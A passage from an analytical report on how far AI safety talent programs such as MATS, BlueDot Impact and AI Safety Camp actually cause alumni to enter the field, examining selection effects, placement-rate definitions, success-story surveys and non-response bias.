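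MATS also argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, so it was not adding many people to the industry. But the program's effect depends on whether they would have worked on AI safety anyway. A machine learning student might have been almost certain to work in AI but unlikely to work on safety. If MATS led that student to work on safety, its effect was large. However, its fellows' ties to the AI safety community suggest that many of them were already heading toward safety work.

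The risk of helping capabilities research does not seem large enough to justify a very strict filter, at least on MATS's own estimate from 2023. MATS judged that one additional typical fellow working on safety would make up for five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because safety research was more neglected and much capabilities work had little importance. For example, an applicant who would otherwise have left AI might have a 20% chance of going into safety after the program and an 80% chance of going into capabilities. Admitting them would add an expected 0.2 safety researchers and cause expected harm equivalent to losing 0.08 to 0.16, so the net effect would still be positive. MATS gave no calculation behind its estimate, though, and anyone who thinks capabilities research does more harm would reach a different answer.

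Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Not all of those jobs would involve capabilities research, and he cautioned that he had produced his career figures quickly.

The shortage of mentors may be a better reason to select for commitment. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 described a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organizations. When a mentor can take only a few fellows, admitting someone who may leave the field means turning away someone who would probably stay. But committed applicants are also more likely to enter the field without help.

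Applicants can be committed without being experienced. For the summer 2026 round, MATS (2026) described an ideal applicant who was strongly motivated to pursue AI safety research, usually had postgraduate-level research experience, and knew about as much about the field as a BlueDot Impact course teaches. It encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet all the criteria. In its call for winter 2027, MATS welcomed technical researchers who had never worked in machine learning. Their baseline could be low if they were only beginning to consider the field, or high if they had already decided to enter it.

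### Credentials and skill

Committed people still have to convince mentors that they can do the work. In three earlier cohorts, MATS used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal as part of admissions. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that the test predicted who got in but not how well mentors later rated them.

| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both a test score and a rating |
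|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that fellows with higher test scores always had higher ratings, and a correlation of 0 would mean there was no such tendency. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

Coding ability may still matter for research despite these results, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and most weak coders were not admitted. A test that separates hopeless applicants from capable ones can look useless if everyone admitted is capable, a problem statisticians call range restriction. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes the same problem in a student fellowship. In autumn 2018 the organisers interviewed 37 people and admitted about 15, so the scores of those admitted may have varied too little to show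 whether they predicted performance. The organisers expected less of a problem in their spring rounds, when they had admitted most applicants.

Selecting on several traits at once can make those traits negatively correlated among the people admitted. For example, a program might score applicants from 1 to 5 on both coding and commitment, and admit anyone with a total of at least 8. An applicant who scores 3 on coding then needs a 5 on commitment, while one who scores 5 on coding needs only a 3. As a result, the best coders admitted will be less committed on average than the other people admitted, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants.

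Something like this may have happened at MATS. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, including "mission alignment", or how far they shared the program's aims. Coding scores correlated negatively with this rating in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). One explanation is that MATS accepted weaker coders only if they seemed especially committed. Another is that some strong coders were more interested in an AI career than in safety. If the second explanation is right, those coders would have a lower baseline rate of entering the field, but they would also be less likely to stay in it after the program.

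Other information in the application predicted mentors' ratings only moderately well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used test scores, education, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and motivation to predict the ratings. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, respectively. The written summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which does not match the table.

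Even these percentages are probably too high. Each regression covered only 55 to 67 people, and a regression on a sample that small will always pick up some chance patterns. With 55 people and seven irrelevant features, a regression would explain about 13% of the variation on average. An applicant's score is therefore at best a rough guide to how well they will do once admitted. MATS suggests that the rest of the variation depends largely on what happens later, such as the choice of project and how well fellow and mentor work together.

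The mentors' ratings also have weaknesses. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who thought highly of a fellow's research tended to rate their mission alignment highly too. Most mentors had also chosen the fellows they rated. The ratings describe how well fellows performed, not how much they improved or what they would have done elsewhere.

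Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization were much more likely to be selected, but fellows with such a referee got only slightly better ratings from their mentors. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* had data on both referees and ratings for only one cohort, in which these fellows averaged 7.65 out of 10 and the others 7.31. Having such a referee did not help predict ratings once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores. The groups contained only 32 and 54 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

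Past publications were a more consistent guide to future ones. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows would publish after the program. In the two cohorts with reviewers' scores, the score for publication record contributed most to the predictions. These figures are probably too high as well, because MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them. Still, one would expect people who had already published research to be more likely to publish again, with or without a fellowship. Some alumni papers are therefore a result of whom MATS admits.

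MATS looks for both skill and commitment, which matter most in combination for entering the field. Someone with a 90% chance of continuing to try to enter AI safety, and a 70% chance of succeeding if they try, has a baseline of 63%. An equally skilled person with only a 20% chance of trying has a baseline of 14%, and an equally committed person with only a 20% chance of succeeding has a baseline of 18%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a program that requires both qualities could have a much higher baseline than one that requires either alone.

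### What two successful applicants reported

Two people who received MATS offers have published accounts of how they applied. One applied for the summer 2024 round after rejections from earlier ones. Twelve mentors invited this applicant to an interview and five made an offer, which was unusual. The mentors were most interested in two pieces of AI safety work on the applicant's résumé, one of them at METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems. The applicant came to believe that lacking such experience had been the main obstacle in earlier rounds. This person was among the candidates mentors wanted most, but turned MATS down for another opportunity that seemed better.

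The other applicant won a place in the autumn 2026 round, working with OpenAI's safety team, with no machine learning experience on their résumé. They had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, had done a software internship at a well-known company, and had written three research papers, none about AI safety. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships. They believed they had done badly on the coding test and that an essay proposing a detailed research project had won them their interview.

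This applicant had almost no record in the field, but they were already interested in AI safety and had a place on a master's course in machine learning. They applied to MATS because they wanted a faster way into the field, and they gave up the course when MATS accepted them. Without the fellowship, they would probably have tried to enter AI safety after finishing the degree. Admission therefore most likely sped up their entry, although on paper they looked like someone a fellowship might bring in from outside the field.

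## How many alumni would have entered the field anyway?

Two published assessments estimate this directly, both for programs less selective than a fellowship such as MATS. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* counts 105 people who took up AI safety work after the course and credits the course with 20 of them. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) estimates that 5–10% of the camp's participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. MATS has published no comparable estimate, but its alumni surveys contain some indirect evidence.

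### Career plans recorded before the course

The 2022 course taught AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its organisers also wanted to motivate participants to work in the field and help them find openings. They offered places to 342 of 450 applicants (76%) and spent about £440 per student.

Applicants had submitted a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. From these applications, BlueDot Impact judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched online for each person's work, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full time. It then used the applications to divide the 105 new entrants into groups.

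| Situation when they applied | People working on AI safety about two years later | Share of the 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 15% |
| Wanted to, and had tentative plans | 85 | 69% |
| Had other career plans, or none | 20 | 16% |

BlueDot credits the course with bringing in the 20 and speeding up the other 85. Twenty of 105 is 19%, so on this account about four-fifths of the new entrants would have reached the field anyway, though perhaps later. The 20 are only 6% of everyone offered a place. The course's placement rate was 36% (BlueDot gives 37%) and its baseline entry rate was 30%, so its effect was 6 percentage points.

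Using plans written down in advance is a strength, because people who now work in AI safety may misremember how committed they were two years ago. But what people planned may differ from what they would have done without the program, so the figure of 20 could be too high or too low.

BlueDot's estimate could be too high because people who had no plan to enter the field, but were applying for a course on AI alignment, might have entered it without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because the topic already interests them, so organisers can never know which later steps the course caused. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also drew much more attention to AI, and may have changed some of these people's plans by itself. BlueDot first says that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but counts all 20 in its conclusion.

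The figure could also be too low, because some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans. BlueDot says only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, not that all of them would have succeeded without it. Applicants also had a reason to exaggerate their interest in an AI safety career, since they wanted a place. Anyone who did so would have been among the 85 even if the course persuaded them.

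The estimate depends heavily on what share of the 85 would have entered the field without the course. The table varies only this share and assumes that the course was responsible for all of the 20.

| Share of the 85 who would have entered anyway | New entrants due to the course | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 19% |
| 80% | 37 | 35% |
| 60% | 54 | 51% |

The share of the 85 who would have entered the field anyway is probably fairly high, because the group excludes participants who had similar plans but never found a way in. But the 19% figure is based on the assumption that all 85 would have done so, and few groups of people with tentative career plans are that successful.

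### First publications after the program

AI Safety Camp's organisers hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess their program. Arb relied mainly on publication records. It followed 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had all run online and were long enough ago for participants' later research to have appeared. Arb looked for people who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or any work that continued it. It also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 responses.

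| How Arb Research counted people | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Same, without those who already had research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Same, if the camp converted nobody who did not respond | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them toward safety research but that they were already heading that way. Arb considered 7.9% its most reasonable figure and gave a 70% probability that future camps run the same way would convert 5% to 10% of participants. That range looks a little narrow, because eight people out of 101 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

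The larger uncertainty is whether the eight would have started publishing without the camp. Many participants were early in their careers, when people are likely to publish a first paper eventually, and Arb had no similar group of non-participants to show how often that happens. Arb itself warned that the camp "draws from people already interested" in AI safety and that those who seem to have changed course may not have needed the camp to do so.

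Removing experienced researchers only partly reduces this problem, because it filters people by how new they were to research, not by whether the camp changed their plans. It excludes people who would probably have published something on AI anyway, but it may also exclude a machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety. It still counts newcomers to research who had firmly decided on a safety career before applying.

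Arb also declared a conflict of interest because two of its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Leech appears in the assessment as a representative example of the researchers the camp produced. These ties matter most for the step from 21 people to eight, which depended on judging individual careers.

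Arb does not seem to have tailored the result to please its client, though. It preferred an estimate less than half its most favourable one, and it also published the 1.6% figure. Holton wrote that he had expected nearly all participants to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who had changed direction.

### Fellows who would have attended without pay

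In October 2024, MATS published survey results from 72 alumni, 46% of those from its first four programs. It reported no figure for how many would have entered AI safety without the fellowship. It did ask about particular achievements, and 78% of respondents thought it at least possible that they would not have produced their publication without the fellowship.

Participants' own guesses of this kind are weak evidence, because they can't observe what their careers would have been without the program. A grateful alumnus may credit a fellowship with a job they would have found through another program, while someone proud of their own initiative may give it too little credit. The 78% also combines people who thought their paper would probably not exist with people who merely thought that possible. Funders can't simply add up such claims across programs, either. One person told MATS that Apollo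 Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without the fellowship, and AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, but a funder who added their claims would count Apollo twice.

The survey also found that 30% of respondents would have taken part in MATS without a stipend, at a time when it paid up to $4,800 a month, by their own account. One evaluator has argued that people motivated enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS may be crediting its program with results that come from its selection of fellows.

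The inference is plausible, but it leaves out the fellows' alternatives. Suppose a person values the fellowship at M, would bear a cost C by going without a stipend, and values their best alternative at A. They will attend unpaid if:

M − C > A

A strong commitment to AI safety raises M and probably also makes someone more likely to enter the field without the program. But a person with a job offer from a good safety team has a high A and would turn down an unpaid fellowship, however committed they are. Someone equally committed who has had no success elsewhere has a low A and might gladly accept. An unpaid program therefore selects for both commitment and a lack of good alternatives, which push the baseline entry rate in opposite directions.

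Some fellows do seem to lack alternatives. One alumnus told MATS they had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints. MATS's leadership has similarly argued that many of the people it rejects are capable researchers or engineers with no better option, and that the realistic alternative to a fellowship is to apply for a grant, move to a city where safety researchers work, and hope that a mentor answers an email. The applicant described earlier who turned down five offers from MATS mentors for something better also fits this picture, since people with the best alternatives may never become fellows.

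Yet someone who lacked good options at the time of the fellowship might have found some within two years. MATS has many returning applicants, which shows that people often keep trying after a rejection. Alumni also differ on what they would otherwise have done. One thought they would have improved their coding first and probably turned to a theoretical branch of safety research later. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all.

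A fellow with savings or a doctoral stipend can also go without several months' pay more easily than one who supports a family. The same money would let them look for a safety job for longer, which is one reason to expect a higher baseline among the 30%. But the question was hypothetical, and alumni answered it after the fellowship, when they knew what they had gained and gave up nothing by saying yes. Some also mention the free food and housing, so they may not have imagined paying all their own expenses.

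Even if the evaluator's reading is correct, the baseline depends mostly on the 70% who wanted some pay. Suppose 60% of them would have entered the field anyway. If the same were true of 90% of those willing to attend unpaid, the overall baseline would be 69%. If those willing to attend unpaid were instead unusually short of alternatives and only 40% would have entered, it would be 54%. These baselines differ by 15 points, but 42 points of each come from the people who wanted pay, and their answers to the stipend question are weak evidence of whether they would have entered anyway. Most people would want some pay, and this group may have been just as determined to work in AI safety.

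### Open and selective programs

AIS Collab Germany, which runs weekly reading and discussion groups, accepted more than 95% of its applicants, so its feedback gives some idea of how many people such open courses reach for the first time. In the winter 2023 round, about half of respondents said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety, even through other courses. In summer 2024, about a quarter said so. Only around 18 of 63 active participants gave feedback in the first round and 8 of 60 in the second, so the summer 2024 figure represents about two people.

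Encountering a subject for the first time is also very different from pursuing a career in it. About a quarter of respondents in each round were considering an AI safety career, but AIS Collab Germany does not report how many of them it had reached for the first time. Most of them may well have been interested before the course began.

Newer assessments count outcomes better than earlier ones did, but they have made less progress in estimating what alumni would have done without the program. In its 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS asked how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answers were research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Any of these could turn a failed job search into a successful one, but they would also help someone who would have succeeded anyway. MATS cautions that the answers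 are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment in 2026. It chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, disclosed the response rate, tried to adjust for non-respondents, and calculated a full cost per outcome. But the assessment had no comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort. ML4Good typically chooses about 20 people from 130 to 150 applicants, partly through interviews meant to find motivated people, so a substantial share of its alumni might have entered the field anyway. An evaluator who examined 17 other programs, including MATS, LASR Labs and BlueDot, found that none had published results for a comparison group.

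The available data cannot show that programs with stricter admissions have smaller effects, because the only two estimates of entry into the field come from less selective programs. The estimates are fairly close, at 6% of people offered a place for BlueDot and 8% of participants for AI Safety Camp, but they measure different things. BlueDot counted people working roughly full time on AI safety in any role, while Arb, which studied AI Safety Camp, counted researchers by their publications.

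A selective fellowship probably has a higher baseline, since mentors favour people with research skills and ties to the field, but its effect need not be smaller. Only 31% of the people offered places on BlueDot's 2022 course newly entered the field, so the course's effect could not have exceeded 31 points even if it had caused every one of those careers. MATS reports a placement rate of 75%, so its effect would be as small as BlueDot's 6 points only if 69% of its fellows would have entered the field anyway. With a baseline of 50%, its effect would be 25 points, about four times BlueDot's, even though two-thirds of its successful alumni would have entered the field without it.

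A fellowship needs a larger effect per person than a course does to justify its cost. BlueDot's figures imply that it spent about £7,500 for each of the 20 people it credits to the course. Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher. At MATS's current rate, the stipend for one fellow is more than $17,000 over twelve weeks, before housing, computing and staff. If half of MATS's fellows would have entered the field anyway and the program raised that share to 75%, stipends alone would cost about $70,000 for each person added. That could still be worthwhile if MATS also makes its fellows much better researchers, a benefit that counting entrants doesn't measure.

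Open programs also supply selective ones with applicants, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. One researcher described leaving a job, joining AI Safety Camp, taking the alignment course at the same time, and then attending MATS twice. Before MATS, this person had spent four months building skills and doing safety research, which had presumably raised their chance of entering the field without a fellowship. The camp may have made a large difference to this career, and that would have raised the baseline against which MATS's effect is measured.

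## Which people are missing when programs count their successes?

A program's effect is its placement rate minus its baseline entry rate. The placement rate depends on whether the program includes people who dropped out, which cohorts it covers, when it checks on them, and what it counts as AI safety work. These choices create survivorship bias when they leave out the people who did badly.

Brandeis University's Heller School gives an extreme example in *Social Impact MBA*, a web page reporting that 99.4% of its 2021–22 graduates "with" a job, internship, fellowship or place in further education had secured it within six months. As worded, the figure counts only graduates who found something, so it measures only how quickly they found it. The percentage would be the same for a class of 160 who all found something, 159 of them within six months, and for a class of 200 made up of those 160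 and 40 others who found nothing.

### One group of 100 people, five placement rates

Suppose a program admitted two cohorts of 50 people, and five in each dropped out and never entered the field. Of the 45 who finished in the older cohort, 27 now have jobs in AI safety. Another nine are doing independent research, a second fellowship or a doctorate on a safety topic. Five had a safety job but left the field, and four never worked in it. In the newer cohort, 18 of the 45 who finished have safety jobs so far.

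| People the program counts | What counts as success | Successes | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | A safety job now | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Everyone who finished | A safety job now | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| Older cohort, finishers only | A safety job now | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| Older cohort, finishers only | A safety job, independent research, second fellowship or doctorate now | 36 of 45 | 80% |
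| Older cohort, finishers only | Any of these at any time since the program | 41 of 45 | 91% |

All five rates are accurate, and the last is about twice the first. Some of the choices behind them are reasonable, such as leaving out the newer cohort, which has had less time to find work. Including it may understate the program's eventual success, but a program can avoid this problem by checking on every cohort after the same interval, such as 18 months. Leaving out dropouts is harder to justify, because the program spent places and money on them too. This probably matters little for a well-paid fellowship that nearly everyone finishes, and more for a free online course. Some people also drop out because they have found a safety job, and leaving them out makes the rate too low.

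A looser definition of success raises the placement rate, but it also raises the baseline, so the program's effect can look smaller. Suppose that, without the program, 35% of the older cohort's finishers would have had safety jobs by now, and 70% would have had a safety job or one of the other positions in the fourth row. If only jobs count, the program's effect on this group is 60% minus 35%, or 25 points. If the other positions count too, it is 80% minus 70%, or 10 points.

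### What LASR Labs, Talos and BlueDot count

LASR Labs says 90% of its past participants "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", but gives no head count, date or definition. Its examples of employers include Coefficient Giving, a funder, so jobs in grantmaking seem to qualify. "Have gone on to work" could also cover people who have since left the field. LASR adds that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in their doctoral programs, but it is unclear whether the 90% includes them. If LASR counted 54 of 60 alumni as successes, and nine of those 54 were doctoral students, the rate would fall to 75% if the students were not counted as successes. LASR used the same 90% when it recruited for summer 2026, so it may have reused the figure without a new count.

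Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, is more open about its numbers, giving the counts behind its percentage. Its appeal to donors, *Support Talos AI policy placements*, reports that 58 of 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) had moved into roles "directly contributing to" advanced AI policy and safety. The rate may understate eventual placements because recent alumni have had less time to find a role.

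Talos also describes an alumni network of more than 100 people but doesn't explain how it relates to the 83. Some alumni may have finished the program after Talos made its count. If there were exactly 100 alumni, between 58% and 75% of them would have found such roles, depending on how many of the other 17 did.

Talos Network also does not state whether it counts the placements it arranges as roles. Fellows spend eight weeks in a reading group and a week in Brussels, and Talos then matches the strongest with six-month paid placements at think tanks, governments and international organisations. It asks donors for €20,000 to fund each junior placement. Talos says that placements improve a fellow's chances of "securing a high impact role", which suggests that it treats placements and roles as different. If ten of the 58 were on placements, the rate without them would be 58%.

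Talos says that a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, independently validated its success. The survey ranked Talos second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. That is good evidence that employers value the program, but employers mostly know the fellows they have hired or worked with, so the ranking can't show what happened to the other 25 alumni. By 2030, Talos aims to have graduated more than 400 people and moved more than 200 of them into AI policy careers, a more modest rate of about 50%.

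BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The fixed time limit is useful because it gives every graduate the same period to succeed. But the figure covers only people who completed a course, and BlueDot doesn't publish the number of graduates or define "impactful role" alongside the figure. Other figures for BlueDot's alumni use different definitions and denominators.

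| Source of the figure | People counted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's study of its 2022 course | 342 offered a place | 123 working on AI safety roughly full time about two years later | 36% |
| BlueDot's 2025 job advertisement | About 5,000 trained | About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | 20% |
| 80,000 Hours' career guide | More than 7,000 reached | Nearly 1,000 in full-time AI safety roles | 14% |
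| BlueDot's website in November 2026 | Graduates, number not given | "Impactful roles" within six months | 25% |

The second figure comes from BlueDot Impact and the third from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Both have a numerator of about 1,000 people, so most of the difference between 20% and 14% comes from the denominator, the number of people trained.

The 25% is probably not the share of all BlueDot Impact alumni who have AI safety jobs. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be over 2,500 people, a very large share of a field that BlueDot says has only a few thousand. Some of the impactful roles may be in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, rather than AI. The figure may also cover only recent courses, or count some people more than once, since BlueDot expects most students to take one course and then another.

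Even a detailed breakdown can leave its categories unclear. MATS published the results of its 2025 alumni survey by cohort, covering 106 of the 123 respondents. In its table, the share of each cohort working at AI safety organizations ranges from 83% to 100%, but the written summary gives "50–80%+". The share at leading AI companies ranges from 50% to 100%. Across all cohorts, about 101 of the 106 are in the first category and 86 in the second, so at least 81 must be in both. Someone on an AI company's safety team might reasonably belong in both, but the table does not show how many of the 81 have such jobs.

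### Independent research and second fellowships

Independent AI safety research counts as AI safety work, but some people choose it over a job, while others do it on a short grant as they look for one. A single count cannot separate these groups, but a second count a year or two later would show who had found lasting work. The donors who paid for the fellowship may also fund the independent research. In that case, the placement shows that the donors still believe in the person, not that an employer wanted to hire them.

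A second fellowship is a weaker sign of success than a job because the person is still in training. Suppose two programs have 20 fellows each, and ten from each go straight into the other. If a second fellowship counts as AI safety work, both programs have placement rates of at least 50% before any employer has hired anyone. In Clay's data, 12 of 62 Talos alumni went on to another fellowship, although some of them will have found jobs later. There are also plenty of opportunities to do several fellowships. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two organisations in the field that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026.

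A second fellowship can still be a useful step. The researcher described earlier who went from AI Safety Camp to MATS probably needed the first program to get into the second. The simplest solution is for programs to report jobs, independent research, doctorates and further fellowships separately, so readers can decide which to count.

### Surveys of people who succeeded

A placement rate is the share of a program's participants who succeeded. Some evaluators instead start with successful people and ask what helped them. This leaves out everyone who attended the same programs but ended up elsewhere.

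The main examples are two surveys by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. In 2020 and 2023, it surveyed a few hundred people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks such as those from AI and engineered pandemics. It used the surveys to evaluate its past grants and decide what to fund next.

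The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Some of the advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about. Of 242 people invited, 217 responded, so non-response was a minor problem. Each respondent received $200 for answering questions that took about three hours, according to Eli Rose, who ran the survey.

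Respondents first described whatever had most increased their expected positive impact, and chose the four most important factors. They later rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and communities. The order mattered, because the list changed people's answers. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on measures based on the list, but 13th or 15th on measures based on what people had mentioned unprompted. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, partly because respondents knew Open Philanthropy was running the survey and may have credited it for funding other items on the list.

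The instructions also asked respondents to compare themselves with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates, who did not necessarily share their wish to do good. This unusual baseline is a sensible way to get people thinking about their lives, but a poor substitute for a talent program's counterfactual. A student who had already decided to work on AI safety would be compared with classmates who had never considered it, and the difference between them would include motivation the student had before any program.

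Asya Bergal, who works on grants of this kind at Coefficient Giving, described the 2023 survey results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Without prompting, 60% of the 329 respondents named a program or organisation that her team funded among their top four influences. The table shows how often respondents named some of the influences.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
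|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX, two bootcamps run by Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 60% therefore reflects the influence of student groups, career advice and conferences much more than that of fellowships, bootcamps and courses. Those programs may still have been effective, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when several of them were new and had few alumni. Bergal also warned that the results might not be representative. Her team had found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was studying, and respondents may have thought of programs the team funded because they knew who was asking.

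80,000 Hours offers the survey as evidence that "fieldbuilding works" without mentioning these warnings. It says that over 60% of several hundred people "in the field" cited a specific project, but some of the respondents were promising people who had not yet established themselves.

### Why 60% of successes does not mean a 60% success rate

The share of successful people who credit a program can be very different from the share of participants who succeed because of it. Let S be the number of successful people, c the share of them who credit a program, and k the share of those people who really would not have succeeded without it. Let N be the number of participants. If everyone who owes their success to the program credits it, then:

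Share of participants who succeed because of the program = (S × c × k) / N

A survey of successful people estimates only c. Suppose there are 300 such people, 60% of them credit a program, and half of those who credit it would have succeeded anyway. The program is then responsible for 90 successes, however many people took part.

| Participants | Successful people who credit the program | Successes due to the program | Share of participants who succeed because of it |
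|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 180 | 90 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 180 | 90 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 180 | 90 | 0.9% |

The survey result would be 60% in every row. A program with a large effect can also get a low survey result. If six of a program's ten participants succeeded because of it, only 2% of the 300 successful people would name it, but its effect would be 60 percentage points. The fact that six respondents named MATS in 2023 is consistent with either a large or a small effect on its fellows.

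The 80,000 Hours guide makes a similar calculation about BlueDot. It assumes, without estimating it, that the courses made each of nearly 1,000 alumni in AI safety roles about 10% more likely to join the field, and treats this as equivalent to nearly 100 careers. If that assumption were right, BlueDot would have been responsible for the careers of only about 1.4% of the 7,000 people it had reached, even though all of those alumni might mention the course when asked how they entered the field.

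### What the funder can learn from success stories

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose acknowledged that Coefficient Giving's 2020 survey results were "primarily data about success stories" and captured very little about people who had started toward this work and then turned away. He expected the survey to be especially poor at detecting programs that put people off, since those who had lost all interest would not have responded. That is a reason to discount one of the survey's more reassuring results, that for all but a few of the 34 influences, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points respondents assigned.

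The funder justifies the surveys partly by how rare such people are. Rose argued that the respondents were a substantial fraction of all the people he wanted to study, and that each might do so much good that an influence named by only five of them was worth knowing about. Following participants forward could be a slow way to find the same information, because if one in a thousand goes on to do exceptional work, an evaluator might have to track thousands of careers to find a handful of cases.

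Bergal points out that many successful people named accidents, relatives and their own temperament as influences on their careers, but they also kept naming the same few kinds of program. If career choices were too chaotic for deliberate effort to change reliably, one would expect few mentions of programs. The pattern is therefore reasonable evidence that programs can matter to people's careers, though some respondents may have named a program merely because everyone with their interests passes through it.

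The surveys also let the funder check some of its own expectations. Before 2020, Rose and his colleagues thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. On the survey's points system, the best performers scored about 40 times as much as the worst. The open questions revealed no widely shared influence that the funder had overlooked. These findings can guide grants even without a measured success rate. But Rose did not adjust the rankings for each influence's size or cost, so a high rank does not establish good value.

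A funder may not need to know how many people participated. If a program costs $9 million and brings 90 people into the field, the cost is $100,000 per person whether it had 500 participants or 10,000. But the funder does need to know k, the share of credited successes that would not have happened otherwise. The 2020 survey asked whether something else would have had a similar impact, but Rose's published rankings count how often and how strongly people credited each influence, without subtracting what would have happened anyway.

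### Founders' testimonials

Stories from founders have the same gap as the surveys. Bergal collected accounts from people whose work she considers valuable, and acknowledges that she "to some extent cherry-picked" them. One is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and credits MATS with its existence. He says the fellowship gave him time to develop a research agenda and helped him find his first colleagues.

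MATS seems not to have brought Hobbhahn into AI safety. He had received a book about the dangers of AI in his first week of university in 2015, had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and already had a grant for safety research when he joined the fellowship. If he is right, the fellowship led him to start Apollo. He is well placed to know how Apollo began, and his account is specific enough to take seriously.

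His story also cannot show how often a fellowship leads to a new organisation. If four of 200 fellows with similar opportunities founded organisations that lasted, those four could give the same testimonials as they would if 100 had succeeded. Evaluators would also need to hear from fellows who tried and failed, and from founders who never had a fellowship. A rate of four in 200 could still be well worth paying for if the organisations do important work.

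Other accounts give little credit to talent programs. Rachel Weinberg, who founded an AI conference called The Curve, credits the friends who introduced her to effective altruism, her own personality, and helping with an earlier conference that had to change venue at the last minute. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had been fairly sure he would go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He says a call with 80,000 Hours made him less perfectionist about choosing a career in AI safety and put him in touch with people who worked in it. His account is better evidence of a change of direction than Hobbhahn's, because he had a definite alternative outside the field.

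## How much can low response rates inflate the results?

Programs often survey their alumni to learn what they are doing, and many alumni don't answer. The resulting non-response bias depends on the share who don't answer and how much they differ from those who do.

Let w be the share of alumni who did not answer, R the placement rate among those who did, and M the rate among those who did not. The true placement rate is (1 − w)R + wM. A program that reports R is therefore wrong by:

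R − [(1 − w)R + wM] = w × (R − M)

A positive result means the reported rate is too high, and a negative one means it is too low. The survey provides w and R but not M, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the true rate could lie anywhere in a range of width w. If half the alumni don't answer, the range is 50 percentage points wide, whatever the other half report.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. That implies about 156 alumni in total, so about 84 did not respond. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were working on alignment, 35 in jobs or internships and 21 as independent researchers.

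| Share of the 84 non-respondents working on alignment | True rate for all 156 | Error in the reported 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 42 points too high |
| 30% | 52% | 26 points too high |
| 50% | 63% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 74% | 4 points too high |
| 100% | 90% | 12 points too low |

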